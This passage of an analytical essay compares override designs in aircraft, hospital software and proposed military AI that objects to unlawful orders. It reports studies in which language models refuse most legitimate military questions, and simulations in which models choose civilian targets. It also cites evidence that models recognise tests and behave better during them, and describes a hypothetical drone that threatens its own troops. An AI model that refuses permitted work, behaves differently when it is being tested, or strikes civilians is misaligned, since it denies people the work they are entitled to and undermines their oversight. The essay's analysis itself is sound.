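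A menu also lets people answer without thinking of a reason, because it supplies several acceptable ones and the quickest way past the alert is to pick the first. The Saudi software had a free-text box too, but free text prevents this only if leaving the box blank or typing random letters has a consequence.

The antibiotic trial had another advantage that designers can't easily copy, which is that guidelines say a healthy adult with bronchitis should almost never get an antibiotic. A clinician who tried to write an honest justification would usually find that he didn't have one. With drug-interaction alerts, clinicians often have an honest reason to give, since about two-thirds of the overrides checked at the Harvard practices were appropriate. Requiring a written reason should therefore work best against actions that are nearly always wrong. If an order's legality is truly doubtful, a competent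 officer could write a plausible justification for either decision.

No trial has varied frequency, readership and menus separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the plan for a current trial, restricts the prompt to patients at elevated risk of an overdose and to three risky kinds of opioid prescription. That should keep the prompt rare and make it more often justified.

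### Three ways to involve a second person

In an independent double check, a second person works from the original order and reaches an answer before seeing the first person's. For example, after a nurse draws up a dose for a child, her colleague reads the order, calculates the dose and only then looks at the syringe. In what researchers call a primed check, the nurse instead holds up the syringe and asks "four millilitres, is that right?", so the colleague knows the expected answer before she begins.

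A pharmacist who must approve a blocked order is a good check on the doctor's knowledge of drugs, because he has different training and may notice a danger the doctor has never heard of. The order stays blocked until he agrees, as it did when Penn's clinicians had to phone the pharmacy about warfarin. But he usually hasn't seen the patient, so he depends on the doctor's account of the case and is a poor check on its accuracy.

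Co-signature is the least demanding check. A senior doctor signs a trainee's order, or a second nurse signs for a dose. The signature shows that the second person agreed, but not what they looked at. Someone who signs after the patient has had the drug can share the blame for a mistake but can't prevent it.

### How well double checks work

Hospitals rely heavily on double checks for dangerous drugs, but the evidence for them is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies. Only three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double checking to fewer errors. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

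The most informative study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), came a little later. Observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check. Nurses completed a check for 93.5 per cent of these, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. The rest were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

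Among doses for which the hospital required a double check, those that received one did not have significantly lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.21). Nearly every check was primed, so the result provides very little evidence about independent checks. The interval is also consistent with a useful benefit. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

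Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and errors were less likely in these doses (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). A nurse who asks for a check voluntarily probably has a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something specific to check. Another possible explanation is that careful nurses both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes.

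Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two mistakes in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs. All the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of the nurses working alone. For a dose miscalculated from the patient's weight, the figures were 33 and 9 per cent. The trial was small and its estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a second person helps a good deal with a visible mistake and much less with one that can be found only by redoing the arithmetic.

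### Deference and shared responsibility

A second person may see the error and still not object. Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown man telephone hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor, and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the box. Of 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to do it when an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Knowing the drug and being able to consult colleagues apparently made refusal much easier. A junior officer whose commander asks for confirmation of an override might lack both the relevant knowledge and anyone to consult.

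Sharing a task can also make each person less careful. The first checker may hurry because a colleague will check the work next, and the second may assume that a competent person has already done it. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested this with automated aids in a simulated cockpit. Two-person crews were about as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong advice. If two officers read the same AI's assessment, the second may add little for the same reason.

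### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose that each checker, working alone, misses 10 per cent of errors. If two checkers judge independently, both miss an error in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases. Now suppose that the second checker simply accepts the first one's answer in a share c of cases and judges independently in the rest. With m as the share of errors that one checker misses, the share that gets past both is:

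missed = m × [c + (1 − c) × m]

If each checker is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the second follows the first in half the cases, both are wrong in 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for independent checkers.

| Second checker | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Always judges independently | 10 |
| Follows the first in half the cases | 55 |
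| Follows the first in nine cases out of ten | 91 |

The result gets worse if the first checker is less careful because he expects a colleague to catch what he misses. If he misses 20 per cent of errors and the colleague follows his judgment half the time, 110 errors in 1,000 get past both, compared with 100 for one careful person working alone.

The formula also assumes that the two checkers miss errors independently. If the order contains the wrong weight for the child, two nurses can calculate the dose separately and agree on the same wrong answer, much as two frozen sensors outvoted the working one on the Lufthansa A321.

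A second checker also blocks some sound orders. If each checker wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound orders, and either can stop an order, two independent checkers stop nearly 4 per cent of them. Adding a second independent checker therefore nearly doubles the false objections while cutting missed errors to a tenth. This is worthwhile when errors are common or catastrophic and a short delay does little harm.

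A two-person override for weapons has to specify what the second officer sees first. If the screen shows him that his commander has already chosen to overrule the AI, that knowledge primes his judgment. To check independently, he would have to read the order, the intelligence and the AI's objection, and record his own answer, before learning the commander's.

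## Proposals for military AI that objects to an order

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a two-person override for armed robots in the late 2000s as part of what he called an ethical architecture. One component, the responsibility advisor, manages the override. Another, the ethical governor, sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that performs them, and it stops any lethal action that breaks its rules. Arkin named it after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. His group built a prototype in simulation with funding from the US Army.

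### How the ethical governor works

Arkin gave the governor prohibitions and obligations. Most prohibitions come from the laws of war and apply on every mission. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, which tell a force what it should attack on a particular mission. Before the robot fires, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is identified" and "the target is near a cultural landmark".
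2. It tests the prohibitions. One of them forbids firing when both of those statements are true. If any prohibition applies, the robot holds fire and the operator learns which one.
3. It looks for an obligation to fire. If there is none, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids the shot.
4. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would disable the target with the least other damage. If even that damage is too great for the target's military importance, the robot holds fire.

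In the first three steps, the rule is:

permission to fire = (no prohibition applies) AND (at least one obligation applies)

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that a robot needs an obligation to kill because it should do so only when its mission requires it, not whenever the law permits it. A human subordinate may presume that an order is lawful, but Arkin's robot treats firing as prohibited by default.

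Like the aircraft protections, the governor depends on correct readings, and Arkin assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle. The fourth step also requires a value for the target's military importance, which is what reasonable officers dispute when an order is doubtful.

### What the override requires

An operator can stop the robot from firing at once, from the console. Making it fire against the governor's decision is much harder:

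- The screen shows each prohibition the shot would violate, with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion. The operator has to acknowledge each one separately.
- A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also authorise the override with a code.
- The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities, including military lawyers and international bodies.

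The design also covers an operator who controls the weapon directly. If a shot would violate a prohibition, the system warns him, and he has to pull the trigger a second time to fire. This resembles the Boeing 777's heavy column, since he can proceed without anyone else's approval by repeating the same action.

Arkin and colleagues write that once the operators override the governor, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the operators "must accept all responsibility". Without an override, responsibility is shared among the commander who authorised the mission, the people who wrote the rules and those who translated them into code. Assigning all responsibility for an override to the operators seems too simple, because the designers should share the blame if the screen gave a misleading explanation.

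The override's purpose comes from Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, who held that a leader may set aside the laws of war only to prevent an imminent catastrophe and must then bear the guilt. It is therefore meant for people who knowingly break the law, but many officers would want it because they think the governor is wrong about the facts. If the governor misidentifies a warehouse as a mosque, an officer who overrules it is not breaking the law, yet he has to acknowledge a violation and the system reports him for it. A better design would have the officer state whether he disputes the facts or is setting aside the rule, and would send the two cases to different reviewers.

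The second key also offers less protection than it appears to, because the operator's immediate superior may be the person who gave the order. Even if someone else gave it, the superior's check is primed, like most of the nurses' double checks. The report to military lawyers is more promising, because the operator knows that someone outside his chain of command will read it. But the lawyers receive it only after the operator has permission to fire.

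Another danger in Arkin and colleagues' logic table is that its single override signal reverses whatever the governor has decided. An operator who used the signal to stop the robot from firing, just after the governor had withdrawn permission on its own, would instead restore its permission to fire. Arkin described a safer arrangement to Communications of the ACM, with a red "don't shoot" button and a separate control for insisting on a shot.

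Arkin and colleagues suggested that it might be wise to leave out the second control, because the system could then err only by not firing. Without that control, the governor would be a hard limit, and soldiers or civilians under attack would get no help from the robot whenever the governor wrongly stopped it from firing.

In their experiment, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and went through the software's pre-mission screens in two scenarios. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in which US forces held back from bombing Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery. The software displayed the right prohibitions, but the experiment did not test whether real operators would make better decisions or use an override well.

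### The legal case for refusal

Grimal and Pollard argue that the law may eventually require commanders to use machines that can refuse orders. They base this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. If an AI can catch a commander's mistakes, they reason, using it becomes one of those precautions, and the commander will have to "respect" its decision not to follow an order. They would divide the check among several independent systems, each making one determination. They apply the idea to its most extreme case, a nuclear launch.

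The first part of this argument is persuasive, because a commander who ignored a reliable and readily available check on his target would struggle to claim that he had done everything feasible. But he can consult a machine without having to obey it. If he hears the objection, has his staff check the intelligence again and then decides to proceed, he has still taken a precaution. Article 57 therefore supports requiring him to consider the objection at least as strongly as it supports preventing him from overruling it.

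Grimal and Pollard would also have the machine check for signs that revenge or self-preservation was influencing the commander, and reject even a lawful order if it found human error. This goes well beyond a soldier's duty to disobey. An angry commander can still be right about the target, so a machine that judged commanders' motives would wrongly block some orders even if it applied the law perfectly.

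Legal scholars have made similar proposals for civilian AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines one by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. Under this proposal, AI agents would refuse illegal instructions by design, and governments would need certification before using them in high-risk roles. Hernandez Delgado objects mainly on technical grounds, since experiments have shown that capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. A military AI that objected to every unlawful order in an exercise might therefore fail to object in the field.

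Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system closer to Arkin's governor. They would register every AI agent, including autonomous weapons, to an identified legal person, and software would check the agent's acts against legal rules as it operated. Registration would make it easier to identify afterwards who was responsible, but it would not help the software decide whether an attack was proportionate. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

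### A drone in Hugh Thompson's place

In *Military AI*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Probasco and Jang (2025) ask whether a drone could act as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai, where American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese villagers on 16 March 1968. Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed several times to protect people and confronted Lieutenant Calley. When Calley told him to mind his own business, Thompson went to get villagers out of a bunker and ordered his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

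One proposal describes a hypothetical drone that can tell unarmed civilians from fighters and speak to the troops below. The proposal calls the drone a tool if it only relays pictures, and a coach if it urges the unit to stop firing but the unit can ignore it. The unit has less freedom if the drone also reports to headquarters a commander who ignores it. If the drone is armed and threatens to shoot, the proposal calls it an enforcer.

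Probasco and Jang do not recommend any of these designs. They want commanders to think about the choice before the technology determines it. They also doubt that a coach would have been enough at My Lai, where Calley could have ignored the drone or shot it down.

An AI that reports its objection to headquarters looks most useful, because it involves someone outside the attack who has the authority to stop it. This works only if that person is listening and disagrees with the commander on the ground. An AI that uses force to stop an attack is far more dangerous, since a drone that mistook fighters for civilians might shoot its own side's soldiers. Refusal may also achieve little, because an AI can withhold only the actions that depend on it, and Calley's men at My Lai used ordinary weapons.

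The table places the proposals on the scale from warning to block.

| Proposal | What happens if the machine judges an action unlawful | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Drone as coach | It objects, and the unit can carry on | Warning |
| Drone that also reports | It objects and informs headquarters | Warning, with a report to a superior |
| Ethical governor, operator in direct control | It warns and requires a second trigger pull | Resistance |
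| Ethical governor with an override | It holds fire until two people authorise the shot | Second person |
| Ethical governor without an override | It holds fire | Outright block |
| Grimal and Pollard's refusing machine | It rejects the order | Outright block |
| Law-following AI agent | It declines the instruction | Outright block |
| Drone as enforcer | It threatens force against its own side | Beyond a block |

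### Whether armed forces would accept it

The practical objection is that armies will not buy weapons that disobey. Probasco and Jang acknowledge that their drone conflicts with long-established American principles of command and delegation. A commander also has to know that a weapon will work before planning an attack around it. Fighter pilots accepted automatic ground-collision recovery largely because it does what they want, but a weapon that refuses an order goes against what its commander wants.

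Probasco and Jang reply that units have been losing independence since navies installed radios on warships. They suggest that leaders in Russia or China might welcome a machine that supervises junior officers whose training or judgement they doubt. That is plausible, but such leaders would mainly want the machine to enforce their own orders, so it would protect civilians only when those orders required it.

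In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) object more narrowly that the state should control when a military AI refuses, because a company with no public authority can limit what an army does if it controls its model's refusals. The company can also change those limits in an update or withdraw the model.

Wei and Shu object to the supplier's limits rather than to legal limits as such. Their own design leaves room for the AI to raise objections that commanders can overrule. Authorised staff could reject the model's output, ambiguous or high-consequence cases would go automatically to higher-level review, and the system would record every human intervention. However, a government that writes the rules can also delete them when they become inconvenient. A supplier's limits are harder for a government to remove, but citizens have no say in them.

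### Does refusal take away the capacity to comply?

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay published by the Center for War Studies in Denmark, Arthur Holland Michel accepts that weapons able to refuse orders might produce the same results as lawful conduct. He objects that the person giving the order would not be complying with the law, because complying requires the ability to deliberately follow the law rather than break it. He argues that a person loses that ability if a machine refuses his unlawful order, and that what he does is then neither compliance nor a violation but "some third thing". Because people widely accept that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires a human who can comply, Holland Michel concludes that machines built to enforce the law could make that standard harder to meet.

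This objection seems overstated even against an outright block. A commander who orders a lawful strike has chosen to follow the law, and a block that was never triggered did not affect his choice. If he orders a massacre and the machine blocks it, he has still tried to commit a crime. The family in the target building survives, which matters more than how his conduct is classified. Holland Michel has a stronger argument if commanders who rely on the block stop thinking about the law themselves, because they would then be unprepared for any order that didn't pass through the machine.

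The argument barely applies to an objection that the commander can overrule. He can still break the law, so if he withdraws the order after hearing the objection, he has deliberately complied. If he proceeds, he is responsible for that decision, and there is a record that he was warned. The objection may also make him better able to comply, because he can't choose to spare people he doesn't know are there.

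This holds only if the officer can use the override, and he can't if it requires a second officer who can't be reached in time. Probasco and Jang treat a person's freedom to disregard a machine as a matter of degree, which fits such cases better than Holland Michel's sharp division.

### How language models choose targets

An AI that objects to unlawful orders must first recognise them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) chose targets when they acted for nations in a simulated conflict. Drinkall ran 90 multi-turn simulations across three regions and counted how often the models attacked civilian objects.

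All three models committed breaches, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis continued, with the average value on Drinkall's scale of simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These figures are a reason not to assume that a general-purpose model will apply the law of war unprompted. They do not measure how often a model would refuse an unlawful order, because nobody gave the models such an order. A model that picks a civilian target while playing a national leader might still identify the same strike as unlawful if an officer asked for a legal opinion. Newer models may also behave differently. A direct test would give a model pairs of orders that differ only in one legally decisive fact, such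 as whether a hospital is still in use, and count how often it objects to each.

### How often models refuse legitimate questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested the wrongful-block rate more directly, by putting 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions as realistic, common requests that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers regard every question as legitimate, so they count every refusal as a wrongful block.

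| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

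A deflection is a vague reply or a change of subject. Some rows total less than 100 per cent because the model returned nothing or lacked the information to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, returned nothing for 12.8 per cent of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute these blanks to separate filters around the model.

The veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal, so a headquarters would see lower refusal rates across all its work. If one request in 50 resembled these questions, a model that refused 95 per cent of such requests would wrongly refuse about 2 per cent of all requests. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones are unsuitable. They keep the veterans' questions private, though American service members and civil servants can ask to audit the test data.

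The scoring may also miss some deflections. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model classified only the replies that contained one, so an evasive reply without such a phrase would count as an answer.

Even so, the differences between models are too large to dismiss. They suggest that these refusals depend much more on each company's policy on violent subjects than on the law of war, which is the same whichever model an officer uses. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as many questions with reasoning as without it, so the extra reasoning did not help it recognise legitimate questions. EdgeRunner's own 20-billion-parameter military model refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, almost the same rate as the OpenAI model it was built on, so an armed force that adapts a commercial model may also inherit its refusals.

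A high wrongful-block rate also makes an objection uninformative. How much a refusal should change an officer's mind depends on the ratio:

R = (share of unlawful requests refused) / (share of lawful requests refused)

In the best case, a model would refuse every unlawful request. On questions like the veterans', R would then be about 3.9 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.05 for GPT 5.2. If one such request in 100 were unlawful, a refusal from DeepSeek R1 would raise the chance that the request was unlawful from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. A refusal from GPT 5.2 would leave the chance at about 1 per cent, so an officer would learn almost nothing from it and would soon ignore such refusals.

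Developers of military models are trying to reduce these refusals, and FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to have none. That is reasonable for questions about enemy tactics or the effects of a weapon. But their tests contain only questions they consider legitimate, so a model that never objects to anything could get a perfect score. A defence ministry would also need to test how the model responds to unlawful orders.

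### American policy in late 2026

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires reviews to check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The 2023 version also says that a weapon unable to complete an attack as its commander intended must stop or request further instructions. That clause does not cover a weapon that carries out an unlawful order as intended. The directive leaves compliance with the law of war to the people who authorise and operate the weapon.

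In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline fell in September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or what it changed. In July, Tan (2026) had argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, since people still disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon.

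The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

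If the doctrine's forecast comes true, there may be no order for the AI to object to, because the AI would propose or begin the attack and a human would have to notice any problem and stop it. A legal check would then have to examine the AI's own choices, as Arkin's governor does.

The Pentagon is also setting up a command to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes concerns speed, scale and cost.

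### Disputes and fielded systems

The best-known dispute over built-in limits is between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025 the company announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. Wei and Shu, relying on press reports, write that by March 2026 the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over the limits on the company's model, especially those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

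That dispute was about which uses a supplier may forbid. A legal objection from an AI that a commander could overrule would raise fewer of the Pentagon's concerns, because the armed forces would keep the final decision. For the same reason, it would not satisfy a company that wanted to rule out certain uses entirely.

Policies outside the United States also tend to address responsible use in general terms. Wei and Shu report that NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises testing, responsible use and systems that allies can operate together. None of these aims requires an AI to object to an unlawful order, though an AI that did so would need thorough testing.

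No fielded military system is publicly known to raise a legal objection that its commander can overrule, though one could exist because armed forces keep many details secret. Arkin's governor was a research prototype, and Probasco and Jang wrote in 2025 that their drone was not yet possible. The closest project they describe is REASON, an American intelligence research programme whose software prompts analysts to look for specific evidence or consider another explanation. Analysts can ignore the prompts, which concern whether a conclusion is well supported rather than whether an attack is lawful.

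## What carries over to military AI and what does not

The table compares the main aircraft and hospital cases with an AI that objects to a strike.

| Case | What the limit measures | Way past it | Who suffers if an override is wrong | Who suffers if a block is wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A330, 1999 flight test | Load, attitude and angle of attack | None in normal operation | Everyone aboard | Everyone aboard | Full back stick lost less height than the standard pull |
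| Boeing 777, 1999 flight test | Load and closeness to a stall | Pull harder | Everyone aboard | Everyone aboard | One hard pull at low speed lost more height than the standard pull |
| A320 at Warsaw | Weight on the wheels and wheel speed | None | Everyone aboard | Everyone aboard | Braking began late and two people died |
| Lufthansa A321 | Angle of attack, from frozen sensors | Switch off an air-data unit | Everyone aboard | Everyone aboard | It lost 4,000 feet and landed safely |
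| Boeing 737 MAX | Angle of attack, from one sensor | Trim or cut-out switches | Everyone aboard | Everyone aboard | Two crashes killed 346 people |
| F-16 limiter | Angle of attack | Hold a switch | The pilot | The pilot | Pilots could usually recover from a deep stall |
| F-16 ground-collision system | Predicted path against a terrain map | Pilot override | The pilot | The pilot | Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s saved |
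| Warfarin with painkillers | Two drugs ordered for one patient | Answer the alert | The patient | The patient | No measurable gain over a passive alert |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | Two drugs ordered for one patient | Phone the pharmacist or enter an exempt use | The patient | The patient | Reordering halved, but four patients missed or waited for a drug |
| Antibiotics for colds and bronchitis | The diagnosis the doctor entered | Write a reason | The patient | The patient | Prescribing fell about 7 points more than among controls |
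| Vanderbilt drug cabinet | Whether a pharmacist has approved the drug | Search in override mode | The patient | The patient | A nurse took out a paralysing drug and the patient died |
| North Carolina opioid law | Days' supply in a first prescription | See the patient again | The patient, or anyone who takes leftover pills | The patient | In one analysis, supplies fell most for patients the law exempted |
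| AI objecting to a strike | Legality | For the designers to decide | Civilians at the target | People the strike would have protected | No public record |

In the aircraft cases, a mistaken override and a mistaken block endanger the same people, and in the hospital cases they usually endanger the same patient. In a military strike, a mistaken override kills civilians at the target, while a mistaken block leads to the deaths of soldiers or civilians somewhere else.

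### A rule for choosing

Suppose a limit has just triggered against an operator who wants to go ahead. The choice between a hard and a soft limit depends on five quantities:

- q is the share of triggers in which the operator is right.
- s is the chance that he overrides a soft limit when he is right.
- r is the chance that he overrides it when he is wrong.
- B is the loss from a wrongful block.
- H is the harm from a wrong override.

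A hard limit costs q × B per trigger on average, because it stops every right action along with the wrong ones. A soft limit costs q × (1 − s) × B for the right actions that operators give up, plus (1 − q) × r × H for the wrong ones they push through. The soft limit therefore does better when:

q × s × B > (1 − q) × r × H

The left side is the harm that correct overrides prevent, and the right side is the harm that mistaken ones cause. The numbers in both examples are invented.

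| | Stall limit in an airliner | Drug-interaction alert |
|---|---|---|
| q, operator is right | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| s, overrides when right | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| r, overrides when wrong | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B, loss from a wrongful block | 100 | 1 |
| H, harm from a wrong override | 100 | 5 |
| Average cost with no limit | 98 | 1.00 |
| Average cost with a soft limit | 20.6 | 0.68 |
| Average cost with a hard limit | 2 | 0.80 |

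In the airliner, the hard limit is much better than a soft one, because pilots who pull towards a stall are nearly always wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, they would have to be right about 29 per cent of the times the limit triggered before a soft limit did better. The soft alert is only slightly better than a hard limit in the hospital. If a wrong override did more than six times as much harm as a wrongful block, instead of five times, the hospital should block the order.

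Making overrides harder helps only if the wrong overrides this prevents would have done more harm than the right overrides it prevents would have averted. Suppose the hospital starts requiring a written reason for each override. If that halves r and leaves s unchanged, the harm from the soft alert falls from 0.68 to 0.38. If it halves both, the harm rises to 0.74, because doctors now abandon many orders that their patients needed. Penn's antibiotic trial could not distinguish these outcomes, because its measure of success included every abandoned order.

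The rule does not account for dangerous actions that never trigger the limit, the time a correct override takes, or workarounds, which make a hard limit softer than its designers intended.

Nobody knows any of the five quantities for military orders. FitzGerald and colleagues measured how often language models refuse soldiers' questions, but they considered every question legitimate, so their results give no value for q. No published trial has measured how often officers would overrule a legal objection, rightly or wrongly. Setting B and H also requires someone to decide how much the lives of a commander's own soldiers count against those of foreign civilians, a comparison that a pilot never has to make.

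### Measured limits and judged limits

Grimal and Pollard compare a machine that refuses orders to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which they say "innocuously overrides human error". They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning system of this kind grounded the 737 MAX. But the comparison would be doubtful even without malfunctions, because a stall limit and a legal limit depend on different kinds of facts.

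Two engineers who read the same working instrument get the same number for an aircraft's load factor. But a proportionality decision weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage, which have no common unit. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that in cyber and psychological operations, neither a metric nor a model's confidence score can replace that judgement, because the worst harms are qualitative and build up over time. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that designers rarely build proportionality safeguards into military systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible.

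A system can also work exactly as designed and still misjudge the people it monitors. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile, when the same behaviour in the countryside may be ordinary civilian life. The landing logic at Warsaw failed in a similar way. It did what its designers had specified, but in runway conditions they had not foreseen.

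Still, the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Engineers and regulators long ago judged how much risk was acceptable and turned that judgement into the 2.5 g limit. Parts of the law of war also depend on facts that a sensor or a database can supply, such as whether a building is a working hospital.

A commander could also make some of the judgement in advance. Filler reports that the United States and several allies increasingly base human control on how people design, authorise and constrain a system, rather than on their ability to interrupt its every decision. A commander might set the number of expected civilian deaths above which the AI must object. The software would then only have to compare an estimate with a threshold, much as a flight computer does. But the estimate could be badly wrong, and a threshold that suits an attack on a missile launcher would be far too high for an attack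 on a single truck. These are reasons to let the commander overrule an objection, and for him not to assume that an attack is acceptable because the AI hasn't objected.

Assaad and Dorsey want people to keep the authority to override an AI's recommendations. They are writing about systems that help select targets, where an override usually means deciding not to strike. Overruling a legal objection, however, means deciding to strike, so their argument supports a commander's power to stop an attack much more strongly than the power to insist on one.

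### North Carolina's opioid limit

Hospitals in North Carolina have tried to build a legal limit into software. On 1 January 2018, the state began restricting first prescriptions of opioid painkillers. Officials wanted doctors to stop routinely prescribing 30 days' supply at a time.

The North Carolina General Assembly's statute *Prescriptions and labeling* allows at most a five-day supply at a first consultation for acute pain, or a seven-day supply after surgery. Software that counts the days can't decide whether pain is acute, because the statute defines acute pain as pain that the practitioner "reasonably expects to last for three months or less". The statute exempts chronic pain and pain treated as part of cancer or end-of-life care.

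Even the part of the risk that can be counted is only a rough measure of the danger. *Association of State Opioid Duration Limits With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* notes that a seven-day supply of one common opioid can range from 42 to 84 tablets, depending on the doctor's instructions.

The law allows an override: a doctor who sees the patient again may prescribe whatever further amount is appropriate. It does not specify how to monitor or enforce the limit, so hospitals decided for themselves. According to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, which reports interviews with 14 administrators and 38 prescribers, hospitals used passive alerts, alerts that prescribers could close, alerts that required a response, and prescriptions with the number of days already filled in. Administrators often called these features reminders even when they were describing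 a block.

Some prescribers mistook the software's settings for the law. One had assumed that the legal limit for acute pain was the three days shown on the screen, and learned during the interview that it was five. *Cookbook medicine*, by Joniak-Grant, Blackburn and colleagues, quotes an emergency doctor who also believed the law allowed only three days. Hospitals could set a lower default because the North Carolina Medical Board accepts shorter prescriptions that are consistent with good practice. But a doctor who believes the law forbids a fourth day will not consider whether the patient needs one.

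Many organisations also narrowed the override. Joniak-Grant and colleagues found that some had prohibited second prescriptions or allowed them only under certain conditions. A patient with a complicated fracture, who had to wait two weeks to see a surgeon, came back to the emergency department about three times for more painkillers. The law also gave doctors no way to write a longer first prescription when they could predict severe pain, and a physician assistant in a burns unit said that nearly all the unit's patients needed a second one. The NC Medical Board (2019) ruled out handing over a second, post-dated prescription at the first visit, reasoning that the law requires the prescriber to decide later, based on how the patient is doing.

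Fear of punishment seems to explain much of this caution. Clinicians spoke at length to Joniak-Grant and colleagues about liability and losing their licences. The statute protects practitioners from lawsuits and professional discipline for keeping to the limit. This removed much of doctors' own risk from a wrongful block, but they still feared the consequences of prescribing too much.

Evidence on the law's effect on prescribing is mixed. *The Effect of the Strengthen Opioid Misuse Prevention Act* (Aran, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied 49 prescribers in one orthopaedic department. The software allowed five or seven days' supply only after the prescriber ticked "YES" to confirm that the pain was acute. The total opioid dose per prescriber fell by 35 per cent between the first nine months of 2017 and the same months of 2018. The study had no comparison group, so part of that fall may have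 had other causes.

In *Intended and unintended consequences*, Maierhofer, Ranapurwala and colleagues used private insurance claims to compare opioids with benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives the law did not target. The table shows how much the length of new opioid prescriptions changed after the law took effect, relative to benzodiazepines.

| Patients | Did the limit apply? | Change in days' supply, per year | 95% interval |
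|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery | Yes | -0.7 | -2.4 to 0.9 |
| Acute pain | Yes | -1.1 | -2.6 to 0.5 |
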